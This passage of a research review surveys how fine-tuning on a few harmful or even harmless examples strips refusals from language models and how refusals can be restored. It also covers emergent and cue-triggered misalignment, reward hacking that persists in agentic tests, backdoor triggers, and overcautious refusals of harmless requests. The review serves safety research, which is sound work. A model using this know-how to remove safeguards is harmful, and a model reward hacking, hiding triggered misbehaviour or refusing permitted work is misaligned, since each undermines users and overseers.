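Repeating the same examples also had an effect. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing harmful, and gave the test requests the same unusual framing as the training data. The model's rate of harmful answers was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

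Newer open models have lost their refusals just as easily. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters on 5 to 100 harmful examples. Before training, the models refused 91% to 100% of harmful test requests. After training on 100 examples, they refused at most 6%, and a safety classifier rated 84% to 98% of their replies unsafe. The number of examples needed varied between models.

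The researchers also repeated the training with more than half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers frozen, so that only the later layers could change. They chose the frozen layers because restoring the original activity there had brought refusals back. With 100 harmful examples, the model still lost nearly all its refusals. With ten or fewer, freezing preserved its refusals, so this method may protect a developer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples.

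### Losing refusals to harmless data

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when the training data contains nothing harmful. In the 2023 study, one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. In further tests on Llama, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more.

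In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) got larger losses from only 100 Alpaca examples, repeated for five epochs. They also tested whether extra safety training would help. The table shows the rate of harmful answers.

| Safety training | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
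| With 256 added refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| With about 10,000 added refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

Using about forty times as many refusals protected Llama somewhat but Qwen very little. Training on 5,000 harmless examples instead of 100 was not much worse, with rates between 58% and 75%.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual examples caused the harmful answers. They used two methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with refusing, but after fine-tuning on these, the rate of harmful answers still reached 53% to 71%.

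The training method mattered much more than the choice of examples. All these runs changed every weight in the model. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, 100 harmless examples produced rates of only 0.1% to 24.5%.

Changing every weight also damaged Llama's general knowledge. On a test where guessing scores 25%, the version with the developer's own safety training fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000. Qwen kept most of its knowledge after 100 examples (74.3% to 69.7%) but lost most of its refusals, so general damage can't fully explain the lost refusals. Still, the 100-example figure applies to a rather destructive way of training.

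### Bringing refusals back

A developer can try to preserve a model's refusals by mixing examples of them into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added refusals to their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with ten refusals and 26.4% with 50. With 100 refusals, as many as there were harmful examples, the rate was still 23.0%.

Repairing the model afterwards has taken fewer examples. Guo and colleagues brought the rate back to 0% with 10 refusals after training on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 refusals after training on 5,000.

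In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained on a single refusal for ten epochs to repair safety. An algorithm chose this example from 256 candidates. The prompt asked how to get around security checks, and the reply declined in two short sentences. The table shows the rate of harmful answers before and after the repair.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | Repaired | After 1,000 harmful examples | Repaired |
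|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

Increasing the number of harmful examples tenfold made almost no difference to the repair. The researchers also repaired GPT-4.1, but with ten examples, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many.

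In Llama-2, refusals of vague, general requests reduced harmful answers more than refusals on a specific subject. After harmful training, the model gave harmful answers 95.2% of the time. Each of three refusals of general requests lowered that rate to 0.3% or less, while refusals on a specific subject lowered it to between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware).

Repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning may take fewer refusals than mixing them into the harmful data, because in a mixture the harmful examples continue in every epoch to train the model not to refuse. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only rough. It is also unclear how easily further training could undo the repair.

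Zhang and colleagues checked that the repaired models could still write database queries, solve mathematics problems, summarise conversations and answer general questions. Performance hardly changed, so the models had not started refusing everything. However, the researchers did not test the models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. All three models in the table gave fewer harmful answers after the repair than they had originally, which might mean that they had become too cautious. Using more than one refusal added little safety and reduced performance on the database task.

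### Reversing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment can also be reversed with far fewer examples than it takes to produce. It is a separate problem from losing refusals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version did.

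The first experiment varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, but with subtly wrong health advice it took only 25%. Because the total was fixed, raising the share also meant more bad examples and fewer good ones, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

The researchers then took a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. That is 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, with 0.5% of answers misaligned afterward.

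The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice had suppressed the malicious answers without fully removing the behaviour that the original examples taught.

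The content of the repair data matters as well as its size. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) compares three sets of 500 safety examples. The set with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed misalignment better than the other two, which were sampled from established safety datasets.

Small differences between these rates should be read with caution. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the measured rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. OpenAI's main test used 44 questions.

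### How a few examples can outweigh thousands

A Bayesian calculation with invented numbers illustrates how quickly a rival behaviour can take over. Suppose the odds that a model should comply with dangerous requests, and not refuse them, start at 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that each new example is ten times likelier if complying is right. After n examples, the odds are

odds of complying = (1/10,000) × 10ⁿ

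If the odds of complying start at 1 to 10,000 and each example is ten times likelier under complying than under refusing, four examples make the odds even, and six make complying a hundred times likelier than refusing. Starting at 1 to 100 million would raise the number needed for even odds to eight. Weaker evidence would raise it much more. If each example were only 1.1 times likelier under complying, it would take 97 to bring odds of 1 to 10,000 to even.

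However, the calculation simply assumes the starting odds. An ideal learner would also have counted the thousands of refusals in its safety training. After 10,000 refusals, each ten times more likely if refusing is right than if complying is, the odds against complying would be a 1 followed by 10,000 zeros, and four new examples would not be enough to overturn them.

Gradient descent differs from this kind of counting because its steps shrink as the model's predictions improve. A model that again has only two possible replies, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, needs about 50,000 examples of refusal to move from even odds to 10,000 to 1 in favour of refusing. It then needs only about 50 examples of compliance to return to even odds.

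By the end of safety training, another example of refusal changes the model very little, while an example of compliance produces a nearly full-size step. In this simple model, an attacker would need only about 12 more examples to overcome ten times as many refusals. This is consistent with the experiments by Guo and colleagues, where adding 10,000 refusals gave modest protection. Real models share weights between many replies, and most fine-tuning software rescales the steps, so their numbers will differ.

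Restoring refusals should be even easier if harmful training leaves them fairly likely, and there is some evidence that it does. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports how likely five models were to begin a reply to a harmful request with a refusal. Harmful fine-tuning lowered this probability from 52–92% to 3–7%. At 5%, the odds against refusing are 19 to 1. If each new example of a refusal were ten times as likely under the habit of refusing as under the habit of complying, two examples would multiply the odds of refusing by 100, enough to make refusal the more likely reply.

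### Changing the first few words

A refusal may be especially easy to overturn because much of it depends on the first few words of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from. On harmful answers to harmful requests, the two models' predictions differed most for the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

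Base models can continue a refusal once it has begun. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training tends to stop there. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so the later words produce small gradients. The proof assumes that the model is almost certain of each later word, but in the paper's measurements the probability of the exact next word levelled off at around 50%, so the proof describes a tendency rather than a strict rule.

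Harmful fine-tuning also changes the opening of a response most. In the 2024 study, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps on 100 harmful examples, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The researchers then repeated the training with a strong limit on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest. With these limits, the rate reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary training. For a version of Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. This is good evidence that the loss of refusals depends heavily on changes to the first few tokens.

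An experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that extra refusals in the training data can make a model much better at continuing a refusal, as well as helping it start one. After the harmless fine-tuning, they began each of Llama's replies with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without further training. The rate of harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256 added refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000. Without the opening phrase, the larger set had given the refusals only modest protection.

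Other training methods reach further into the reply:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training examples. Between tokens 20 and 100, this suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.
- *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, which changes their predictions throughout the reasoning and the answer.
- *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before it decides how to respond, and most of the change occurs during that assessment.

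Deeper training does not necessarily stop fine-tuning from overturning refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to return to a refusal even after the first words of a harmful answer. The resulting model kept more of its refusals when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but harmful examples could still remove them. Shallowness makes refusals easier to overturn, but it can't be the only reason fine-tuning removes them.

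### Is the other behaviour still in the model?

The odds calculation assumes that the rival behaviour is available before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption for emergent misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of them interpretable. They trained the autoencoder on the activity that GPT-4o's pretraining text produced in the model, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples.

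The most influential was one they called the "toxic persona", which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers without fine-tuning. When they weakened it in misaligned models, malicious answers became rarer. The original model must therefore already have been able to behave this way, probably because it had learned to imitate such characters in pretraining.

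The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although none of the model's answers in the test were misaligned. This fits the odds calculation, since a rival behaviour can become much more likely before it shows up in a sample of answers.

These results show that the feature can cause misalignment, but they don't establish that fine-tuning works mainly by strengthening it. The researchers found nine other features with similar effects, several of them related to sarcasm, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model. Domingues and colleagues describe the explanation as contested. Other researchers attribute emergent misalignment to the intentions the training data implies, or to the training process itself, and have tested their explanations on different models and data.

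Models can still recognise harmful requests after harmful training has stopped them refusing. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the original models' internal activity. It still worked after the models had lost their refusals, with scores between 0.75 and 0.995, where 0.5 is chance. A similar classifier worked almost as well on base models that had never had safety training, so the ability to recognise harmful requests comes from pretraining. Its survival therefore doesn't show whether harmful training erased the habit of refusing or only hid it.

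Guo and colleagues looked for the habit of refusing inside Llama after harmless fine-tuning. Words typical of a refusal still became more likely in the later layers, but words typical of compliance overtook them. When they replaced the last layer's activity with the same layer's activity from the safety-trained model, 96.9% of the original preference for refusing returned. This recovery is less impressive than it sounds, because the model does little after its last layer except turn the activity into probabilities.

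*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a method for recovering abilities lost in fine-tuning by removing part of the weight change that fine-tuning made. The method also restored refusals in Llama models, without using any safety examples. This would be expected even if fine-tuning had erased the habit of refusing, because removing part of the change moves the model back towards its original weights.

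Zhang and colleagues explain their single-example repair by the structure of the gradients. In the models they studied, 20 directions accounted for at least 86% of the strength of a refusal's gradient. This concentration is partly unavoidable, because a gradient from one short text can't have more independent directions in any weight matrix than the text has tokens. The main directions for one general refusal also overlapped strongly with those for the average gradient of 256 refusals (0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is a complete match). This overlap is better evidence that training on different refusals changes the model in much the same way.

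A useful control would be to fine-tune a base model with no safety training on the same single refusal. If the base model learned to refuse just as quickly, the repair would not depend on anything left over from the original safety training. If the base model needed hundreds of examples, the damaged model must have kept something that the base model lacks.

### Where a few examples are not enough

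A few examples can overturn a model's behaviour only if the model already has an alternative behaviour to replace it. If the model has never connected a trigger with a response, it first has to learn the connection, which helps explain why the date-triggered password backdoor often needed about 1,000 examples. Answering Michael in German needed 500, although the model could already write German.

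The Bayesian calculation also gives the wrong answer for harmless data. A helpful reply to a request for a recipe is equally likely from a model that refuses dangerous requests and from one that never refuses anything, so an ideal learner would learn nothing about refusals from any number of such examples. Yet 100 harmless examples removed most of the refusals from Llama and Qwen. Gradient descent can do this because each reply opens with something other than a refusal. Training makes such openings more likely, and this partly carries over to dangerous requests.

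Well-known facts are probably harder to overturn than refusals. A model has been trained on "Paris is the capital of France" in many forms, and the same fact also affects what it predicts about embassies, train journeys and French presidents. A few examples that name Lyon as the capital might change the model's answer when asked for the capital, since it would give "Lyon" a low probability and the training updates would therefore be large. They would have much less effect on those other predictions. A refusal is closer to a single decision that many requests share, which is why one example can change the response to hundreds of them.

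The experiments with harmless data offer partial support. After Qwen had been trained for a science test, the 100 Alpaca examples lowered its score only from 96.1% to 91.4%. However, those examples did not contradict any scientific facts, so the experiment did not try to overturn them. The difference is clearer in the repairs, where 50 refusals were enough to restore Llama's refusals after it had trained on 5,000 harmless examples. Its general knowledge score rose by only about two points or less and stayed close to guessing. Refusals contain no general knowledge, so they could have restored it only if the earlier training had hidden it rather than destroyed it.

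## Does showing the right response work better than adding more good data?

A developer who wants to remove an unwanted response can add good examples of any kind, or examples that show the right response in the situations where the unwanted one occurs. The second approach has usually worked better. General good examples also help, but mostly in situations like those they contain.

### An analogy with entrenchment and preemption

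These remedies resemble the two hypotheses about children. Under entrenchment, every use of "laugh" counts against "she laughed me", so an entrenchment-like remedy adds good data on almost any subject. Under preemption, only sentences like "she made me laugh" count, so a preemption-like remedy shows a good answer where the model might otherwise give a bad one. The definition Guo and colleagues use for verbs requires the two forms to compete "in the same communicative contexts". For safety data, the context would be the kind of request, its format and any instructions that come with it.

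This is only an analogy. Children learn to avoid forms they have never heard, while a model with a bad habit has often trained on examples of it. Entrenchment also concerns the uses of a single word, which is much narrower than good data in general. Even for verbs, the evidence for preemption in models is mixed, since Wang and colleagues found signs of it mainly when they pooled evidence from many verbs.

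The analogy suggests a testable prediction. For the same number of good examples, those that match the problem situation should work better. A positive result would not prove that models preempt, because a training step affects similar prompts most whether or not two responses compete.

### Matching the form of the requests

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, an early study of safety data, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals of dangerous requests. Harmful answers began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the data). The ordinary instructions alone gave little protection. A model trained only on them gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand.

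The form of the dangerous requests in the safety data also mattered. Some models were trained on questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. The models trained on questions obeyed malicious instructions more often.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, tested the effect of form more thoroughly. They took data for tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions, rewrote it in ways that looked harmless but weakened refusals, and fine-tuned models on it. They also tried mixing safety examples into this data, either in their standard form or reworded by another language model to match the data's format and style. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers for three versions of one task, with safety data mixed in at 10%.

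| Version of the task data | No safety data | Standard safety data | Matching safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| B | 29.4% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 28.3% | 12.1% | 0% |

For Llama-2, matching safety data usually kept the share of harmful answers below 5% at a mixing rate of 1%. With standard safety data, that share stayed above 40% for at least one version of the task, even at a mixing rate of 50%. When the researchers combined all three versions in one training set, standard safety data raised the share of harmful answers from 7.5% to 27.9%, while matching data lowered it to 0%.

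This is strong evidence that the form of safety examples matters, because the two sets had the same underlying content. But it does not fully test the analogy. Both sets show refusals of dangerous requests, so the experiment compares a close match with a looser one rather than with good data in general.

Adding more safety data doesn't reliably make up for a poor choice of examples. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into training on school mathematics. A few examples from one dataset greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. With another dataset, harmful answers became more common as its share of the training data grew. The paper suggests some of the examples were poor and others covered too narrow a range of risks.

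### General data against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a defence closer to adding good data of any kind. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of subtly bad answers in one of four fields and mixed in 5% of general data, or about 270 helpful replies to harmless requests. For some models they selected these replies at random, and for others they chose them for their likely effect.

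The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to everyday questions and to questions in the field of the bad data.

| Bad data | Everyday: no defence | Everyday: random | Everyday: chosen | Own field: no defence | Own field: random | Own field: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% | 21.7% |
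| Medical | 19.8% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 52.0% | 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 17.2% | 18.2% |

General data removed most of the misalignment on everyday questions but had almost no effect on bad answers in the original field. Kaczér and colleagues counted this as a success because they wanted a defence that would still let customers teach a model a narrow task. A developer who had accidentally trained on bad medical advice would not, because the model would still give bad medical advice.

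The good data in the defence matched the situation it protected, so these results don't show that good data of any kind would work. The defence used everyday requests and worked on everyday questions. Bad answers remained on legal and medical questions, for which the models saw few good answers.

The method for choosing examples also has something in common with preemption. The researchers compared each reply's average surprisal per token in an aligned model with its average in several misaligned ones, and scored it by

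(surprisal in misaligned models − surprisal in aligned model) / surprisal in aligned model

leaving out a small constant that keeps the score stable. A high score means that a misaligned model would probably have said something else, so the reply competes with a worse one, as preemption requires. The chosen examples worked better than random ones in all four fields, but only slightly better for security, and each figure comes from a single run.

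Kaczér and colleagues also argue that general data works better than data from the same field. They compare their results with OpenAI's study of GPT-4o, in which misalignment appeared even when 75% of the health advice was correct. The comparison is loose, because the models differed and OpenAI replaced bad examples with good ones instead of adding good ones to the bad. Still, OpenAI's result fits the idea that training on correct health advice mainly protects the model's own health advice. OpenAI's repair with up to 200 good examples also fits this idea, because secure code was better than health advice at stopping the model from writing insecure code.

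Researchers could repeat Kaczér and colleagues' experiment with 270 correct legal answers in place of the 270 general examples, then ask the legal and everyday questions again. If good data protects only the kinds of question it covers, the legal answers should improve more than they did with the general examples, and the everyday answers less.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Good data can also leave a gap that is much harder to find than one covering a whole subject. In conditional misalignment, a model answers standard test questions well but behaves badly when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues found it after mixing in benign data (as with the poisonous fish recipes), after inoculation prompting, and after following the harmful data with training on good data.

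To test this later training, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. With a system prompt that asked for code, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.41%, about ten times as high as without the prompt.

That remainder of 0.41% is small, about ten of the 2,400 answers in such a test. Models trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code had given misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same prompt. Later training on unrelated conversations therefore seems to have removed most of the conditional misalignment as well, which is evidence against the idea that only matching data helps.

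A more realistic case suggests that much more misalignment can remain. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used chat-like prompts to safety-train models that had learned reward hacking. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

Giving a harmless reason for the bad behaviour in the training data has a similar weakness. In one dataset, users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes, so a model can write it without bad intent. GPT-4.1 seemed aligned after training on this data, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the test questions mentioned preparing material for a class.

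The source of the training answers also mattered. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Training on its own answers would have required less change to the model, because the prompt alone was enough to produce them.

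None of these remedies trained the model to respond well when the cue was present, as a preemption-like remedy would. Benign recipes without fish cannot show what a good fish recipe looks like, and contrastive clean data can even strengthen the link between a trigger and bad behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) presents a preemption-like remedy for inoculated models. The method collects the good answers a model gives without the inoculation prompt, then trains the model to give the same answers with the prompt.

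This approach requires the developer to know the cue. That is easy with an inoculation prompt, because the developer wrote it. Dubiński and colleagues think a developer is unlikely to guess which features of the harmful examples now act as triggers if those examples got into the data by accident.

### Needless refusals as overgeneralisation

Training a model to refuse can also teach it to refuse too much. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious responses to more than half of these prompts. It overgeneralised, extending refusal to requests that merely share words with dangerous ones.

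The training set contained 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful replies, ten times the number of safety examples, but they did not prevent the needless refusals. A calculation with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 dangerous requests contain a violent word such as "shoot" or "kill", and only 20 of the 20,000 ordinary instructions do. The table shows how often a request with such a word calls for a refusal.

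| Training data | Requests with a violent word | Share that call for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1,220 | 98% |
| With 20,000 more ordinary instructions | 1,240 | 97% |
| With 400 harmless look-alikes | 1,620 | 74% |
| With 1,200 harmless look-alikes | 2,420 | 50% |

In the original set, refusing whenever a violent word appears is almost always right, and doubling the ordinary data hardly changes that. Adding four hundred answered requests about killing weeds or shooting photographs makes the rule much less reliable, so the model has to use something else to decide which requests to refuse.

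Bianchi and colleagues likewise suspect that their training data had too few examples like the test prompts. Their guess is plausible, because the response that competes with a needless refusal is a helpful answer to a request that sounds dangerous, and ordinary instruction data rarely includes such answers.

In Eiras and colleagues' experiments, safety data that matched the user's format typically led to more needless refusals than standard safety data did. Still, every fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless prompts than the original Llama-2, which refused 78%. A developer who adds closely matched refusals probably needs to add closely matched harmless requests as well.

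### Training on what not to say

Developers can also show a model the wrong response and train against it, which parents rarely do with grammar. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (change in log P(preferred) − change in log P(rejected)))

The changes are measured relative to the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one does so faster. The surprisal gap for verbs, such as Guo and colleagues' +0.73 bits, has the same ambiguity.

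Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain how pushing one response down can lower others. They call it the squeezing effect. Suppose a model has four possible responses, and one large training step pushes down a response that was already unlikely:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 80% | 89.0% |
| Preferred | 15% | 8.7% |
| Another acceptable one | 4% | 2.1% |
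| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

Penalising the rejected response lowers its score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. The most likely response gets by far the largest increase, so it gains probability while all the rest lose it. DPO also pushes the preferred response up, but in a long reply the two pushes soon act on different words and may not cancel out.

Ren and Sutherland found that during DPO, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the preferred and rejected responses both became less likely, as did every rephrasing they tracked. The probability moved to whichever words were already most likely. Those words do not necessarily form a good answer, and the researchers suggest that this shift is one reason models start repeating phrases.

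The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely, so Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on both responses before using DPO. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to a normally trained model's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. Both responses in their data were usually reasonable, but using this method for safety would mean first training the model to give harmful answers.

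*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, also attributes the squeezing effect to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from good ones, and concludes that the effect is not an inherent flaw of preference training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to the downward pushes too, and reduces it with a different optimiser.

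### When the lost probability goes to the opposite answer

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability, and show that it can be harmful. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely.

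The cause lies in how a model represents words. It gives each word a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. Suppose there are only two numbers, one for how negative a word is and one for how common it is as a reply:

| Word | Numbers | Effect of one step on its score |
|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 |

To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", training moves its internal state in the direction of the difference between them, (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). Each word's score changes by the product of its own numbers with this direction, so the score for "No" changes by 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1 and the score for "Never" by 3 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −3. The gap between them grows by 2, as intended, but both scores fall. The main difference between the two words is that "No" is less negative in meaning, so moving in this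 direction favours "Yes".

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They prevented this by removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations, which worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred response.

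The problem Ren and Sutherland describe arises when the model would hardly ever have given the rejected response, and the one Razin and colleagues describe arises when the rejected response is too similar to the preferred one. Preference training should therefore work best on mistakes that the model makes and that are clearly different from the right answer.

### When the right word never catches up

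Similar responses can cause trouble even without negative examples. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained small models on ten sentences whose correct next word had a similar alternative, as "longing" has "yearning". The loss fell steadily and the probability of the correct word rose, but in some cases it never exceeded that of the alternative.

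A model's loss can fall while it still gives the wrong word a higher probability, because the loss depends only on the correct word's probability. If that probability rises from 10% to 30%, the loss on that word falls from 3.3 bits to 1.7 bits. But if a wrong word rises from 20% to 40% at the same time, it is still the more likely of the two.

Both words can rise together because a step towards one is also a step towards the other. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni measure the similarity of two words on a scale where 1 means that the model represents them identically. Early in training, the gap between their scores should grow at a rate roughly proportional to

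learning rate × (1 − similarity)

The similarity is 0.85 for "longing" and "yearning" and 0.30 for "purpose" and "meaning", so the gap should grow about a fifth as fast for the first pair as for the second.

Whether the correct word comes out ahead also depends on how the model is trained. With LoRA at a low learning rate, the overall score favoured the rivals for all ten epochs. At four times that rate, "longing" was still unresolved in one model, SmolLM-360M, while several other words came out ahead. When all of that model's weights could change, all ten correct words came out ahead within 11 steps. "Longing" took nine steps and "purpose" took ten, so similarity didn't determine how long a word took.

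The experiments used small models and ten hand-picked sentences, and Prakash and Dontabhaktuni warn against applying their figures to ordinary fine-tuning. The problem should matter less for refusals, which differ from compliance in their first few words. It could matter more for insecure code, because a safe program and an unsafe one may differ by a single line. A developer who trains on safe programs should also measure the probability of the unsafe versions, since a falling loss on the safe programs doesn't show that the unsafe ones have become less likely.

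### Choosing a remedy

When fine-tuning makes a model lose refusals, the evidence favours showing it the right response over adding more good data. A few refusals in the format of the new training data protect the model better than many in another format. Training on helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous is probably also the better remedy for needless refusals, but there is less evidence for this.

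A small amount of general data works well against emergent misalignment in everyday conversation, and the developer does not have to know exactly what went wrong. It works poorly against bad answers in the field where the model learned them, and correcting those requires good examples from that field. When misalignment depends on a known cue, the developer should include good responses to prompts that contain it. If the cue is unknown, later training on general data is still worthwhile, but passing the standard tests is weak evidence that the misalignment is gone.

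## What decides whether a behaviour survives later training?

A learned behaviour can survive several further stages of training or disappear within a hundred steps. The content of the later training often matters more than the amount. Unrelated data tends to weaken a behaviour slowly, while data that shows a different response in the same situations can replace it almost immediately.

### Why models forget

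A training step adjusts a model's weights only to lower the loss on the current batch. All of the model's behaviours share those weights, so a step on a cookery article can also change how the model answers a dangerous request. If later batches contain no such requests, the loss is the same whether or not the model still refuses them, so later steps will not repair the damage.

How much a training step makes a model forget depends on the example. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) studies whether training a model on one example it had got wrong will make it get a particular earlier example wrong. This pairwise view fits Ren's account, in which a step on one example affects another more when the model treats the two as similar.

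Whether a behaviour survives also depends on whether successive training steps push in the same direction. Suppose a planted reply has odds of 100 to 1 on triggered prompts, and each later step shifts the natural logarithm of those odds by 0.001. If every step lowers the odds, they become even after about 4,600 steps. If each step is equally likely to raise or lower them, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical total shift grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so it would take about 21 million steps to reach the same size.

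### The output changes before the ability disappears

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found both fast and slow forgetting in the same models. They pretrained models on an artificial language in which every symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways, like synonyms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six. The other three had made up half of the expansions in the models' output, but soon almost disappeared.

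When a missing expansion appeared earlier in a text, the models still used it to predict what came next nearly as well as if it had been one of the three that remained in training. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth slowed the two kinds of forgetting by different amounts. The missing expansions took about ten times as many steps to disappear from the output, while the ability to understand them took about 100 times as many to fade. The calculation above gives the same pattern. If each step shifts the logarithm by 0.0001 instead of 0.001, reaching even odds takes 46,000 steps when they all go in one direction, or about 2.1 billion when their directions are random.

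Luo and colleagues also changed the training loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of expansions that were already very unlikely. The ability to understand them still faded at the same speed, which is good evidence that random drift caused the slow decline. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could prevent it.

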